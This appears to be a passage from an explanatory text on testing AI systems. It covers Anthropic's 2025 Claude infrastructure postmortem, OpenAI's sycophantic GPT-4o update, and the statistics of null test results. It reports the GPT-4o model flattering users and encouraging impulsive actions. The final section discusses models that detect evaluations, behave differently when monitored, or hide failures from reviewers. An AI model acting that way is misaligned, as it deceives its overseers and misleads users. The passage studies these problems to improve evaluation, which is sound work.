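Anthropic had a fault of this kind the year before its problems with Claude Code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

| Fault | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests with short texts went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4, from August 5 until a fix that began on September 4 |
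| Wrong server setting | Unlikely text appeared in replies, such as Thai characters in English | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, from late August to September 4, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests the other two faults affected.

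About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people, because each person sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. The chances were not actually independent, because once a request had reached the wrong server, the user's later messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than others. Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude, misrouted at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so its customers had much less reason to complain.

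Anthropic tests releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks and small canary groups. It says these missed the faults partly because the evaluations were noisy. The evaluations also didn't capture what users were noticing, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that marks only the final answer can miss a mistake that a user reading the reply would see.

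Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad replies. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the decline users complained about seemed random. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and planned to run them continuously on the live system. Running them there matters for the routing error, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server cannot encounter it. Anthropic also asked users to keep reporting problems, saying that their reports had helped it isolate the faults.

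Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how provisional a report of no problems can be. On September 9 Anthropic listed two faults as resolved. On September 12 it added that one had also affected Opus 3, and ten minutes later it said it saw no ongoing issues. According to the post-mortem, the routing fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud service until September 16, or Bedrock until September 18. On Google's service the error affected fewer than one in 250,000 requests, so no practical sample would have revealed it.

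### When engineers can't reproduce a fault

Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it there despite extensive investigation. The company still reversed the change on Sonnet 4.

Failing to reproduce a fault is a null result, so the rule of three applies. If engineers send 300 test requests and none fails, the fault could still affect 1% of requests under those conditions. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 1,000, they need to send about 3,000 requests.

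The test conditions must also match the live ones, which was difficult with this bug. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so engineers could make it disappear by switching on their tools to look for it. In the 2026 case, an unrelated experiment also hid a fault from the engineers looking for it.

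An older workaround had also hidden the compiler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 for a different fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause of that fault, and this exposed the bug. The months without errors had been evidence only that the software worked with the workaround in place.

Reversing the change on Sonnet 4 was reasonable, although the published account doesn't establish whether that model ever had the bug. Suppose engineers thought there was a 50% chance that it did, because it used the same code as Haiku 3.5, and their tests had only a 30% chance of reproducing the bug if it was present. If the tests didn't reproduce it, the probability would fall to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5), or 41%. Engineers also found that an exact method of choosing tokens no longer slowed the system much, and Anthropic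 accepted the small loss of efficiency.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A team can also have plenty of data and working tests but measure the wrong thing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

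Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations on stored questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

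The user ratings were especially weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes this probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI's A/B tests also use these ratings, and a model that has learned to earn approval will tend to be rated well whether its advice is good or bad.

Bayes' rule shows how to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. If a sycophantic model and a balanced one are equally likely to pass a test, a pass shouldn't change the estimated probability that the model is sycophantic, no matter how many users take part. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad releases and 20% of good ones. Their unease then triples the odds that a release is bad, raising a 10% probability to 25%.

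These percentages are invented, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about nearly every release, their unease is weak evidence of a problem, and acting on it every time would delay many good updates. OpenAI could still have designed a test for whatever the testers had noticed. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases on the basis of testers' judgements, even when A/B tests look good.

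Testing the update's parts separately had not revealed the problem either. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Monitoring after the release found the problem faster. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

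### Systems that behave differently when observed

All the calculations so far assume that a system fails as often during a test as it does in ordinary use. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which suggests that they may behave differently in tests. They also cite research warning that a model could appear cooperative when it expects monitoring and pursue other goals when it thinks detection is unlikely. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to tell whether a model is trying to subvert the monitoring itself.

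A model that detects a test may still behave just as well outside it, and the passages that Rao and colleagues quote mostly describe what a model could do. But the possibility that a model behaves worse outside tests weakens a null result. Suppose an assistant recognises 90% of test conversations and always behaves well in them, while in the other 10% it behaves as it does with customers. If 300 tests reveal no failure, the rule of three limits the failure rate in tests to 1%. The failure rate with customers could be as high as 10%, because only a tenth of the tests show how the assistant ordinarily behaves.

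The shop can reduce this problem by making its tests resemble real conversations, with ordinary spelling mistakes and plausible order numbers. It can also randomly select live conversations after they have ended and label them, so that nothing in a conversation reveals whether a reviewer will read it. If the failure rate is clearly higher in the live samples than in tests of similar questions, the shop should stop relying on the tests until it knows why. This comparison works only for failures that reviewers can recognise, so a system that hides its failures from them would pass.
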